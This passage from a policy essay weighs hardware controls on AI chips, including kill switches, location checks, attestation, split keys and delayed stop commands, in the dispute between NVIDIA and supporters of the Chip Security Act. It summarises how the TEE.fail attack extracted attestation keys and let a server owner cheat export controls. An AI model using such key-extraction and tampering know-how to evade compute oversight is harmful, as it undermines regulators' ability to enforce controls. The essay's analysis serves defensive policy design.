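David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in the company's statement against kill switches that a hardwired one would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is a good argument against designs like Petrie's, which build the public key into the circuitry so that a smuggler can't replace it. The chipmaker can't replace it either if the matching private key is stolen, and can't change the mathematics behind the signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20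 proposed controls, warns that if a method built into hardware becomes obsolete, owners have to replace the hardware. Petrie would reduce this risk by using several methods in each chip, so that breaking one would not unlock the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replied to NVIDIA that a location check would run separately from the customer's work, much as temperature monitoring does, and could not slow or stop a chip. It also rejected the comparison with the Clipper chip, which needed new hardware and used secret algorithms. A location check, it said, would need only a software update, could not read customers' data and would operate openly.

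These replies are convincing about location checks, but one of them depends on a trimmed quotation. The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA's defence of "software features, controlled by the user", but leaves out the word "optional" just before it. That word is important to the disagreement because a bill could make location checks a condition of export, and they would then not be optional.

The two sides are mostly discussing different things, so both can be right. NVIDIA attacked kill switches, while its critics defended location checks and said they opposed kill switches too. In a law journal note, Shao (2026) is sympathetic to the bill's aims but argues that its ambiguous language could harm the American chip industry. Shao proposes changes to balance economic security against cybersecurity risks.

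Petrie does defend off-switches, which he thinks would be especially valuable if the risks from AI changed quickly, for example if a leading laboratory discovered that a common way of developing AI produced power-seeking systems able to make bioweapons. If that danger is realistic, an occasional wrongful shutdown may be acceptable. The risk of stopping honest customers' chips is harder to justify if the purpose is only to make smuggling less profitable, because the benefit is much smaller.

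### Weaknesses in today's trusted hardware

Attestation works only if the keys stay inside the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys. Ansari describes the history of SGX, an Intel system for running programs in a protected area, as a warning about how hard this kind of protection is to achieve.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a weakness called TEE.fail, which let someone with physical access to a recent Intel or AMD server obtain keys that the main processor uses for attestation. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on such a processor alongside the AI chip, and the researchers passed NVIDIA's check while running work outside the protected area. They did not need a government's resources to do this, though The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the weakness in a real attack.

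Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel does not undertake to protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and, according to The Hacker News, had no plans for a fix. This position is more reasonable than it sounds for cloud computing, where the data centre has guards and a provider that attacked its own customers would risk its business. But it leaves a serious gap in export enforcement, because a suspect may own the server and can spend months alone with it. Ansari cites a similar warning from RAND, a research organisation, that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's own operation against physical attack.

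A timed location check would use the key inside an NVIDIA chip. TEE.fail concerned keys in the main processor, so it does not show that anyone can copy the NVIDIA key. A report covering the whole server is harder to trust.

Physical attacks are also hard to carry out in bulk. Ansari divides attackers into companies avoiding rules, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A state's laboratory could probably alter one chip, but altering thousands would cost too much. Tampering with the design or the factory is a greater worry, because one change could affect every chip produced. Ansari concludes that controls don't have to be tamper-proof as long as they make cheating more expensive than obeying for the first two groups and leave evidence for inspectors when a state cheats.

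For export controls, these weaknesses mostly make attestation less effective, not more dangerous. A chip's owner can use them to cheat the regulator, as users could cheat the government with Clipper, but the weaknesses don't let a stranger control other people's chips. They are a greater concern for customers who rely on confidential computing to protect their secrets.

### Safeguards and their costs

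Splitting the disablement key among several holders makes a theft less likely. If any three of five holders must approve a stop command, and each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing its share to a thief, the chance that a thief gets three shares in the same year is about one in 100,000. But the risks wouldn't be independent if the holders all bought the same equipment, since one flaw could expose every share. Collecting several approvals also takes time. That is tolerable for stop commands, which are rare enough for people to examine one by one. Holders signing billions of licences would have to automate their approval, and a forged request that got past one system might get past the others.

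Petrie also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips, which weakens the premise that one theft would harm many users. With ten keys for the 100,000 chips, the incident in the illustration would stop 2,000 chips instead of 20,000. But if each key had an independent 1 percent chance of theft, the average loss would remain 200 chips a year, because thefts would happen about ten times as often. Smaller incidents would still be an improvement for most people, since losing 20,000 chips at once could be a national emergency, while losing 2,000 would be an inconvenience. That benefit would disappear if the issuer kept all ten keys in one vault and a thief took them together.

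Limiting how quickly stop commands take effect is probably the easiest way to reduce the harm. A chip could warn its owner and wait 24 hours before obeying a stop command, which would give the chipmaker time to cancel it with a second key stored elsewhere. The chip itself has to enforce the wait, because a thief with the key could bypass a rule on the issuer's server by sending commands from another computer. The delay would give a smuggler one more day with a stolen chip, which hardly matters after months of use, but it would matter far more in the emergency Petrie has in mind.

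A limit on scale, such as stopping no more than 100 chips a day, is harder to build into chips because each one would need a count of how many others had been stopped.

Licences need protection against the opposite failure, in which nobody can renew them. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, backup copies of the keys in different places, and emergency delivery by satellite or hand-carried storage device. Longer licences give engineers more time to repair the service, but they also let a smuggler do more computing before the licence expires. Backup copies help the key survive an attempt to destroy it, but each one is another copy that someone could steal.

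A control could also slow a chip instead of stopping it, which reduces the harm from both attacks and mistakes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that can reduce performance by degrees. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. A one-day job would then take more than three months, so most customers would see little difference from a shutdown. At half speed, many services could continue, but a smuggler could make up the loss by buying twice as many chips.

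Owner consent offers only limited protection against theft. An owner who can remove attestation or location software can limit the damage once a problem becomes known. But agreeing to have a feature installed does not stop a thief from using it later. To prevent that, the owner would have to approve each stop command, and no smuggler would approve one. Requiring consent therefore has little downside for features that only report on the chip, but it defeats the purpose of features that disable it.

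A hidden flaw is less likely to survive until an attacker finds it if the chip's design is public. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that its other security features rely on. Publishing Petrie's main design would reveal no secret keys, because the chip stores only a public key. But attackers can read a public design too, and chipmakers may not want competitors to see how a control fits into the rest of the chip. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check, Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits, which destroys expensive products.

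Outside testing should be the easiest safeguard for NVIDIA and its critics to agree on, since NVIDIA itself says that good security requires "independent validation". *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside study of NVIDIA's confidential computing system, set out to "demystify" it so that other researchers could build on the work, which suggests that NVIDIA's own documents had left much unexplained. Google's discovery about AMD's updates shows that outside testing can find serious faults.

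Testing takes money and time, and the two sides disagree about how much must be done before the law takes effect. Industry groups want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" first, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which objects that nobody can do this without deploying them. A trial period like the one CSET recommends would avoid that problem for location checks, because a failed test would do little more than produce a wrong location. But a full test of a kill switch would have to shut down working chips. Testers could start with a few hundred chips that nobody needed, but they would learn little about how a command would spread through 100,000.
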